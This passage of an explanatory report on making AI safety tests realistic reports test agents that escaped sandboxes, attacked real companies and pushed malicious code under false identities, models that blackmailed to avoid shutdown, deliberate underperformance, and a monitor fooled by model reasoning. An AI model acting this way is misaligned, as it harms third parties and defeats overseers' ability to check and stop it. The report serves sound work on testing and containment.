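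An average can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. If a judge spotted the simulation every time in 1% of pairs and guessed in the other 99%, the score would be 49.5%. If that 1% contained all the runs in which an agent was denied access and had to decide whether to bypass the restriction, the simulation would look nearly perfect but be useless for predicting whether agents bypass restrictions. Testers could guard against this by reporting the score separately for each tool and for runs that contain a refusal or an error.

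In their other check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own runs with simulated tools and compared its rates of misbehaviour with those in the real runs. According to OpenAI, the rates matched "just about, within error bars". This check is more useful than the judge's score because it tests for the kind of environment error that spoiled some of the chat forecasts.

A model redoing its own work is also the easiest case for the simulator, because the model will often make the same calls again and the simulator can copy the old results. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path, and a new model's worst surprises will probably occur in those cases. The simulation showed GPT-5.5 to be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A harder test would be to check that forecast against GPT-5.5's later behaviour inside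 OpenAI.

### Re-creating real tasks from their first message

Testers can also have a model build the whole scenario. Anthropic does this with an automated auditor. Testers write a short instruction, called a seed, that tells the auditor what situation to set up. The auditor then simulates the user and the tools, and adapts to what the target model does. Anthropic has publicly released a version of this software, called Petri.

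Seeds for safety tests tend to describe dramatic situations that coding agents rarely meet in ordinary work, such as an opportunity to tamper with a shutdown script. To find out how realistic the surroundings were when the task was ordinary, Ahlqvist and colleagues seeded each audit with the first user message from one of 50 real deployment transcripts and compared the auditor's re-creation with the original.

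Two improvements to Petri were tested on four target models. Critique refinement, which uses extra computation to criticise and revise the simulation, made the results more realistic for all four. Running the target inside a deployment-style harness made them more realistic for three but less realistic for Claude Opus 4.7. Using both improvements did not consistently beat using the better one alone, and a significant gap between the audits and real deployment remained.

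OpenAI's simulator came much closer to parity than Petri did. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the judges and tasks differed, but the gap probably arose because OpenAI's simulator had the actual code and tool results, while Petri had to generate everything after the first message. If so, a tester with old logs and a snapshot of the database should restore those before trying to make generated material more convincing.

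Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that their realism scores can be intransitive. Version A of a simulation can score as more realistic than B, and B as more realistic than C, while C scores as more realistic than A. The scores therefore don't always place simulations on a single scale, so a developer couldn't sensibly promise to keep its tests above a fixed level of realism.

### Test agents that reached real systems

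In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted on real computers. Such tests measure how well a model can attack systems, so testers usually run them without the filters that protect the public product.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. The attack was apparently an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

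The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents involving real organisations, found in a review of 141,006 runs. All three happened in test environments from Irregular, an outside firm. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. One invented target had the same name as a real company, and a model attacked the real company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.

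The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR and then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents live internet access during a cybersecurity exercise so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a public software project to accept malicious code. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents did not try to break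 out of their sandbox, since they already had internet access.

Those 10 runs were nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs were not independent, which makes these rates less informative. One agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them. A shared live environment can therefore distort the results as well as cause harm, because each run may change the conditions for the next.

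### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, arguably reasonably, that the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models claimed to believe. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

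The new diagnosis comes largely from resampling, in which researchers change some of the evidence and restart the model from a chosen point in the old transcript. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, but resampling showed that its behaviour depended much more on whether it appeared to have permission.

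| Change to the transcript | Only read from the real system | Went further, such as changing data or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Domain record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Notice from the system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic also had its auditor re-create the exercise with a simulated internet and a task that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with a harmful action, the model had indicated that at least part of the situation was fake.

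The models were right that nothing in the simulation was real. The test therefore measures how readily a model causes harm when it believes nothing is real, and it may act differently when it believes otherwise. The simulated result for Mythos 5 is still worrying, because in the real incident the same model convinced itself that nothing was real and was wrong. Anthropic is cautious about how far the newer models' results carry over to real systems. It expects the rates to be too high, because the auditor actively tries to bring out bad behaviour and writes messages from simulated people that can read as if a model wrote them.

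Even the ranking of models depends on the scenario. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer throughout, but in its published figures for a second scenario, about escaping from a sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%.

Simulation lets researchers study models that would be too dangerous to connect to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it with another model simulating every tool call. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, this model attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating makes such attacks more likely. The experiment provides less evidence about the production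 models, because although they never attacked in any variant Anthropic ran, all the variants were simplified simulations of one known attack.

### Designing a realistic test that stays contained

The safest default is to simulate the tools and run any real commands in a sealed copy. Before the summer, Anthropic relied largely on the environment's configuration to seal its cybersecurity tests, so one mistake was enough to open them. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the access keys stored elsewhere. Testers should also have the model being tested try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds.

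AISI still wants its exercises to be realistic, but it will now require a reason for granting internet access and will limit what agents can reach. If an agent needs the internet only to download tools, testers can put copies of those tools inside the sandbox. This loses little realism and removes the agent's internet route to real people.

Testers could give each invented company an ordinary name, after confirming that no real organisation uses it, and make its address work only inside the sandbox. This would be more realistic than an address ending in ".example", which nobody can register but which is an obvious sign of a test. The retailer should also replace customers' email addresses in copied order records with ones that it controls, so that a test assistant can't write to real people if someone leaves the mail server connected.

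Testers should also tell the agent what it may and may not touch. Anthropic recommends an instruction ("You should not access the internet") over a factual claim ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The factual claim would then be false, which gives the model reason to treat whatever it reaches as simulated. A clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely, which supports this advice.

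But an explicit prohibition makes the test easier than production if real operators don't write one. An agent that behaves well when told exactly where to stop may misbehave when its instructions are vague. The retailer could include the prohibition in any test that touches real software, then use simulated tools to run the same tasks without the prohibition.

Anthropic advises testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents tend to look outside the permitted area when they can't find one inside it. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. Removing impossible tasks altogether would hide an important weakness, because agents face them in deployment, as when a customer asks for a refund that the system can't make. So Anthropic has added impossible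 tasks to its simulated tests, where an agent that looks for another way can't hurt anyone.

OpenAI argues from experience with its long-running model that tests should last as long as real runs. The incidents support this. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company, so a short test would have shown nothing wrong. Longer runs also give an agent more time to do damage, so it is more important that someone can stop them.

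AISI's agents acted on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, until general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. Monitoring built for the test could have stopped the agents sooner, and AISI is now adding it. Anthropic has built a monitor that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

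Such a monitor shouldn't depend on the agent's explanation. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A simple rule that ends the run whenever the sandbox contacts an unapproved address would not have that weakness.

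The agent also needs a working way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to end the run, but the exit command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for a solution and broke into a third party's machine. Checking the exit command before the test would have taken almost no effort.

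Good records help testers discover failures sooner and learn more from them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress criticise Anthropic because the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident took about seven months to find, partly because the first review used an agent to search for relevant transcripts and the agent missed some.

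Transcripts alone aren't enough, since noze reports that 7% of those METR examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed. Testers should also log network traffic and tool calls somewhere the agent can't write. They should record which environment each run used, so that a fault in one test can lead investigators to related ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the same partner had built all four of the evaluations in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. For each tool result, the log should state whether it came from a real program, came from an earlier run or was made up by the simulator. If the agent does something alarming, testers can then check whether it was reacting to a situation that could really occur or to a simulator error.

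## What can a realistic test say about rare failures?

However realistic the retailer makes its test, it can run only so many conversations. Suppose it replays 3,000 old chats, about a month's traffic, with the candidate assistant, and the assistant never gives a customer's account to a thief. If it would do so in a share $p$ of all chats, and the chats are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ chats is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

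$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system has no failures in a test of 3,000 chats, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If 3,000 chats is a month's traffic, a perfect score is therefore compatible with an average of three stolen accounts a month after launch.

Large companies can run far bigger samples, but they also have far more users. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

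$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, a developer would need to test about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, it would happen about ten times each week.

### The detection threshold for GPT-5.4

Seeing a failure once may not be enough, because somebody has to notice it among hundreds of thousands of ordinary replies. When Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a very low rate, they had to work out how low a rate their audit of production traffic could detect. They assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour with at least $m = 10$ examples in the sample. They also allowed for up to $M = 10$ unknown types, and wanted at most a 5% chance of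 missing any type at or above the threshold. The threshold $\theta_\star$ is the lowest rate that satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta_\star) < m] \le \frac{0.05}{M}.$$

With $N$ at about 700,000 turns, this gives a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

The rule of $3/n$ would have given 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten examples, which raises the threshold to about 2.2 per 100,000. Allowing for ten unknown types accounts for the rest.

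The calculation assumes that the audit detects every behaviour with ten or more examples. If the audit reliably detected only behaviours with at least 100 examples, the threshold would be about 18 per 100,000.

Even with perfect recall, the threshold is high for a popular product. At a billion turns a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur more than 28,000 times daily. That may be tolerable if the behaviour is misusing a browser tool, but not if it is helping with a weapon.

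### Oversampling risky conversations

Testers can find more failures by sampling more of the conversations where they expect them. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this in future versions of their simulation, then correcting for the skewed sample. The correction is the weighted sum used for prevalence, $\hat P = \sum_k w_k \hat f_k$, where $w_k$ is each kind of conversation's share of real traffic, not of the sample.

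Suppose a company has a million old chats but can replay only 10,000. A classifier marks 1% of the million as risky, perhaps because the customer mentions a changed email address. The assistant fails in 0.2% of the risky chats. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 risky chats and probably show no failures. The company instead replays 5,000 risky chats and 5,000 others.

| | Risky chats | Ordinary chats |
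|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Chats replayed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures found | 10 | 0 |
| Contribution to prevalence, per 100,000 chats | 2 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on that contribution | 3.4 | 59 |

The estimate is 2 failures per 100,000 chats, and without the weights it would have been 100. But the company has looked at only 5,000 ordinary chats, so it can't rule out 59 failures per 100,000 from them (last row). A plain random sample of 10,000 with no failures would have given an upper bound of 30 per 100,000 for all traffic. Oversampling gives a much better estimate of the failures the company expects, but a weaker guarantee about the rest.

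The method depends on the rule for sorting the chats, because one failure among the 5,000 ordinary chats would add about 20 per 100,000 to the estimate, ten times as much as all the risky failures combined.

Better classifiers make such mistakes less likely. OpenAI has developed a recursive sampling method called LASER, which should help testers find failures by combining logistic classifiers (simple statistical models that sort items into two groups) with reasoning models to identify the data most worth evaluating. But to estimate how common failures are from any targeted search, testers must also know how likely each conversation was to be sampled, and every kind of conversation must have had some chance of being included.

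### Making rare replies more common

A model can answer the same message in many ways, so a failure may be rare even among replies to one harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

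Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by changing its activations in a direction associated with harmful output. They then drew replies $x_i$ from the unsafe version and gave each harmful one a weight, equal to its probability $p(x_i)$ under the real model divided by its probability $q(x_i)$ under the unsafe one:

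$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version produces 250 harmful replies in 500 attempts, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimate is $250/5{,}000/500$, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful replies.

Angell and colleagues report that their method produced estimates matching those from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They had to leave out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, because ordinary sampling gave no usable estimate to compare with. The match is therefore little evidence that the method is accurate for rates far below 1 in 10,000, where it would be most useful.

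The assumption most likely to fail is that the unsafe version misbehaves in the same ways as the real model. If half of the real model's harmful replies take a form that the unsafe version almost never produces, 500 samples will probably miss that form and the estimate will be half the true value. The formula is still correct on average, because that form gets an enormous weight on the rare occasions when it appears, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably get an estimate that is too low.

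Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how well various methods reproduce a model's real failures. They drew a billion short replies from a very small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and labelled them for simple behaviours such as using a swear word. This gave them genuine examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000, which they could compare with the output of each method. No method reproduced the behaviours accurately while using little compute. Rewriting the prompt and changing the model's activations took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Further training on genuine examples worked better when enough compute was available, but the testers first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling, which takes the large amount of compute they were trying to avoid using.

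These results don't contradict those of Angell and colleagues, who could use a well-studied direction for refusing harmful requests. A tester looking for a less familiar failure may not have such a direction.

Importance sampling also requires a trustworthy judge of harm and, if testers build the unsafe version this way, access to the model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They show how to extend the formula to conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn, but this multiplies the errors too. A typical twofold mismatch per turn could become a factor of about 1,000 after ten turns.

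Other methods avoid building an unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes one that follows many partly written replies at once, sorts them into bins, and makes more copies from some bins than from others. If a bin has total weight $W_b$ and the tester continues $n_b$ copies from it, each copy gets a weight of $W_b/n_b$. For example, a bin that holds 1% of the probability could supply 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.01%. The estimate stays correct on average, but the extra copies help only if the bins separate replies that are heading towards a failure from those that aren't.

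Testers can also extrapolate from a model that fails more often. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes measuring the failure rate in interpolated models, where failures are common enough to count, and extending the trend to the model of interest. If the failure rate fell from 10% to 1% to 0.1% across three evenly spaced models, the trend would give 0.01% at the next step. According to the post, this straight line on a logarithmic scale is an empirical pattern and may not hold in other settings.

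### When the rare thing is the input

A model may also fail reliably on inputs that are themselves very rare. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out a simple version of this problem. Given a model $M$, a distribution of inputs $D$ and a target token $t$ (a word or piece of a word), the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t],$$

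the share of inputs for which the model's output is that token. They wanted to reduce the total probability of inputs that cause bad behaviour, instead of finding bad inputs one at a time and training on them.

Testers can again use importance sampling, with inputs that make the target token more likely. Another method, QLD, works on the activations just before the model chooses its output. Testers split each activation into a component that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combine every component with every remainder. 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations, which is enough to study much rarer events.

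The combinations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, points out that QLD ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated, so its estimates can be biased. Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, according to the post on interpolated models. But Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* that the experiments used transformers with only one to four layers. Predicting one token from such a small model is very different from predicting whether an agent will delete a customer's records.

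### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities can reveal a pattern even if the model never misbehaves in the test. Anthropic compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements at several shallow depths.

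If a query has elicitation probability $p$, its score is $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for the riskiest queries,

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, solve for $\psi_n$ at the size of the deployment, and convert it back with $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$. In practice, the number of zeros in the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. An invented example shows how fast the risk can rise:

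| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Sampling replies is an impractical way to measure a chance of 1 in 100 million, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the model's output probabilities to calculate the chance of one fixed harmful sentence directly. This takes little compute but leaves out all the other ways the model could give the same dangerous information.

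The forecasting method was tested on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability. Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been much larger. Many of these involved tiny probabilities, where even a large relative error changes little in practice. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

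In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real replies and searched them for key words. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast's central assumption is that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues deliberately studied only the effect of scale, and they acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can change the line's slope. The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times the size of the test, and going from thousands of queries to billions would be a much longer extrapolation.

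Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for a similar forecast. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The researchers estimated $F$ from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and found that it predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This test is easier than it sounds, because the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests and the researchers split it at random. Most requests in the 70% therefore probably had other versions of the same request in the 30%.

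Among 25 harmless-looking rewrites of a question about spreading xenophobia, the worst raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Even a precise estimate for one wording can therefore be useless for predicting how the model will respond when thousands of people ask in their own words.

### What more sampling cannot repair

All these methods need some contact between the test and the conditions that produce the failure. If a new model comes with a new tool, old conversations may never give it a reason to use that tool. Let $w$ be the share of future chats that involve the new use, $f$ the failure rate in those chats and $P_{\text{old}}$ the rate in the others. The overall rate is

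$$P = (1-w)P_{\text{old}} + wf.$$

Suppose the retailer lets its assistant send refunds to a new bank account, and 2% of customers use this. If $P_{\text{old}}$, the failure rate for the old uses, is 0.01%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to just over 2%. Replaying more old chats would make $P_{\text{old}}$ more precise but leave $f$, the failure rate for the new use, unknown. Reweighting the old chats can't help because none of them include the new use. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

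Letting a model work for longer can have the same effect as giving it a new tool. A persistent model like OpenAI's has few opportunities to take unwanted actions in short chats, no matter how many of them a tester replays.

The formulas also assume that failures are independent, which is a poor assumption when thousands of copies of one model read the same web page or exchange messages. The roughly 700 OpenAI test agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not fail independently. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and fails in one per million on average. That could mean ten failures every day, or none for 999 days and 10,000 on the next. In the second case, a two-week sample has about a 1.4% chance of including the bad day, no matter how many conversations the testers collect from each day. And 10,000 failures in one day could overwhelm the staff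 who are meant to correct them.

Sampling also can't reveal behaviour that a model shows only in situations it doesn't identify as tests. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### Stress tests and their hit rates

Adversarial stress tests can reach some of these cases because testers create the conditions instead of waiting for them to appear in traffic. The retailer can give the assistant its new refund tool, write a hundred stories that a thief might tell, and keep rewording the ones that nearly work. Real thieves will do the same. For a harm that must never happen, one successful attempt is enough to justify a fix. OpenAI presents its simulations as a supplement to red-teaming and targeted tests.

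The share of attacks that succeed in a test doesn't measure how often failures happen in production, because it depends heavily on how hard the testers try. If a request works once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who tries it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success, while a tester who tries it once will almost never succeed.

The choice of prompts matters too, as GPT-5.4's results on OpenAI's difficult prompts show:

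| Category | Difficult prompts failed | Production rate per 100,000 turns | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 146 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 failed the violence prompts two and a half times as often as the sexual ones, but sexual content was eight times as common as violent content in production. No single conversion factor would therefore turn the test failure rates into the production rates.

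Searching harder for failures can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser may find an input so strange that no user would ever send it, or miss a common failure because it searches the wrong kind of input. A tester who finds a successful attack can judge its importance by estimating how often people would send something similar and how fast the attack would spread once published. Past traffic gives some evidence about frequency but almost none about spread.

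## How close to production must a test be for each safety claim?

GPT-5.4's frequent failures on the violence prompts are good evidence that it can produce violent content, but poor evidence of how often it does so in production. How realistic a test has to be therefore depends on what the tester wants to claim. The table lists six claims the retailer might make about its new assistant.

| Claim | Must match production | May differ | Should differ on purpose |
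|---|---|---|---|
| A failure is possible | The part of the system that fails, in a situation that could really arise | How common the situation is, who the user is, the consequences | More pressure and stranger requests than usual |
| The new model is safer than the old one | Whatever affects the two models differently | Anything that changes both failure rates by the same factor | More of the difficult cases |
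| A failure has a given prevalence | Inputs, users, safeguards, tools, state and length | Consequences, if people would behave the same without them | Only the sampling, if the tester corrects for it |
| A dangerous capability is absent | The tools, time and attempts available to a determined user | Ordinary users and requests | Safeguards off, expert help, extra training |
| A safeguard works | The live configuration, on every route into the system | The harmful content, if a harmless stand-in triggers the same check | Attackers more skilled and patient than most |
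| The system is fit to release | The planned release, including its monitoring | Depends on the claims it combines | Fewer users at first |

### Possible failures, comparisons and prevalence

One credible instance is enough to refute the claim that a model would never fail in a particular way. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. In their experiments a year earlier, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These results refute such a claim even though few users will ever create the situations tested.

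A test failure is evidence about the deployed assistant only if it could also happen in production. Suppose the retailer's tester persuades the assistant to send a refund to a stranger, but only because the tool simulator wrongly reported that the stranger had passed the identity check. If the real check could never make that mistake, the tester has found a fault in the simulator. Similarly, a failure by the model without the retailer's filters shows what the model can do, but the filters might stop it in production.

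Comparing two models takes more care. Let $k$ be a model's failure rate in production divided by its rate in the test. For a new model A and an old model B,

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B} = \frac{T_A}{T_B} \times \frac{k_A}{k_B},$$

where $P$ is the production rate and $T$ the test rate. An unrealistic test still gives the right comparison if $k$ is the same for both models. But suppose A fails half as often as B in the test, and A's production rate is three times its test rate, perhaps because it is better at recognising tests. If B's is only 1.2 times its test rate, A will fail 25% more often than B in production. Something like this could easily happen, since Hsu and Arnesen found gaps that differed by up to 27.2 points between models from one company.

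The new model may also be used for different work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model so far, but also as probably its riskiest, because people give a more capable model harder work and supervise it less. If the retailer's new assistant makes half as many mistakes per refund but handles three times as many refunds, the total number of mistakes rises by half. Which model appears safer can also depend on the scenario. When Andon Labs, an outside tester, told models to maximise profits in a simulated business, an early version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than two older models.

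Claims about how often a failure happens in production need the most realistic tests, because anything that alters the mix of requests or the failure rate changes the estimate. Tests can sometimes leave out real consequences, though. Replaying a customer's recorded message doesn't require moving real money, because the customer has already written the message. This doesn't work in a longer conversation, since a customer who hasn't been paid will keep complaining.

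### Showing that a capability is absent

A model that fails at a dangerous task may have refused, held back or needed a better prompt. Testers have to rule out those explanations before claiming that it can't do the task, so they usually switch off the safeguards and put a lot of effort into eliciting its best performance. They should also allow as many attempts as a determined user would make, because a model that fails once may succeed on a later try.

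Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The model succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Optimising the prompts did not significantly raise its success rate, and a version trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse. But Anthropic did not train the model on this task, so the company can't rule out that the model underperformed on purpose. In a different evaluation, the model deliberately chose a worse submission to look less suspicious.

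Stronger elicitation isn't always more informative. Anthropic points out that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would make it unrealistically good at hiding things. The test would then measure an ability that the training had created.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticises the evidence for an upper limit on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do by itself. That evidence was mainly a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR doubts would reliably catch new abilities. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

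Tests can also become too easy. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. Such tests can still show that a model has an ability, but they can't rule out more advanced ones.

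### Showing that a safeguard works

Whether a safeguard works depends on how the operator has set it up, so testers need to test with the filters, login checks and permissions at their launch settings. They also need to know where the safeguard is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats took place over eleven months. Even a perfect test score for the filters would have provided no evidence about those chats.

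For a safeguard against attackers, the weakest route matters more than the average across routes. Suppose the retailer's filter stops 99% of thieves on the website, but the phone app connects to the assistant without the filter. If 5% of thieves use the app, the filter stops about 94% of all thieves. Once thieves learn that the app bypasses the filter, they will all use it, and the filter will stop none of them.

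Testers should also attack harder than most real attackers would. Anthropic monitors agents inside the company for harmful actions. The current monitor caught 97% of the attempts at hidden side tasks in which the model reasoned at length. A METR staff member then spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring, and it caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy from that exercise.

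Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to discover such a strategy, because it has no information about the monitor's weaknesses and gets no feedback on its attempts. This may well be true, but the safeguard then depends partly on the model lacking this information, and a developer that relies on this should say so in its safety claim.

A tester can keep the attack harmless by asking for a refund to a test account, as long as the system treats that account like any other. But a filter that blocked every message would pass this test, so the retailer also needs a sample of ordinary messages to measure how often the filter blocks honest customers.

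### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues have proposed rules for deciding which claims survive when a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. They pick one behaviour and score it on the same tasks in two sets of conditions, one with the usual cues of a test and one resembling ordinary use. If $P_T$ and $P_D$ are the average scores in the test-like and deployment-like conditions, the Evaluation Differential is

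$$\mathrm{ED} = P_T - P_D.$$

For a harmful behaviour, a negative value means the test makes the model look safer than it is. The definition covers any difference in behaviour between the two conditions, whether or not the model recognises the test.

Pooling test and deployment results would hide the difference between them. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that misbehaves in every test and never in deployment has the same 50% average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

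To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide the difference by the typical spread of the scores:

$$\mathrm{nED} = \frac{\mathrm{ED}}{\sigma_{\text{pool}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pool}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_D^2\right)}.$$

Here $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations in the two conditions, and $\epsilon$ is a constant between 0.001 and 0.01 that keeps the result stable when the scores hardly vary. The result can be read on the same scale as Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

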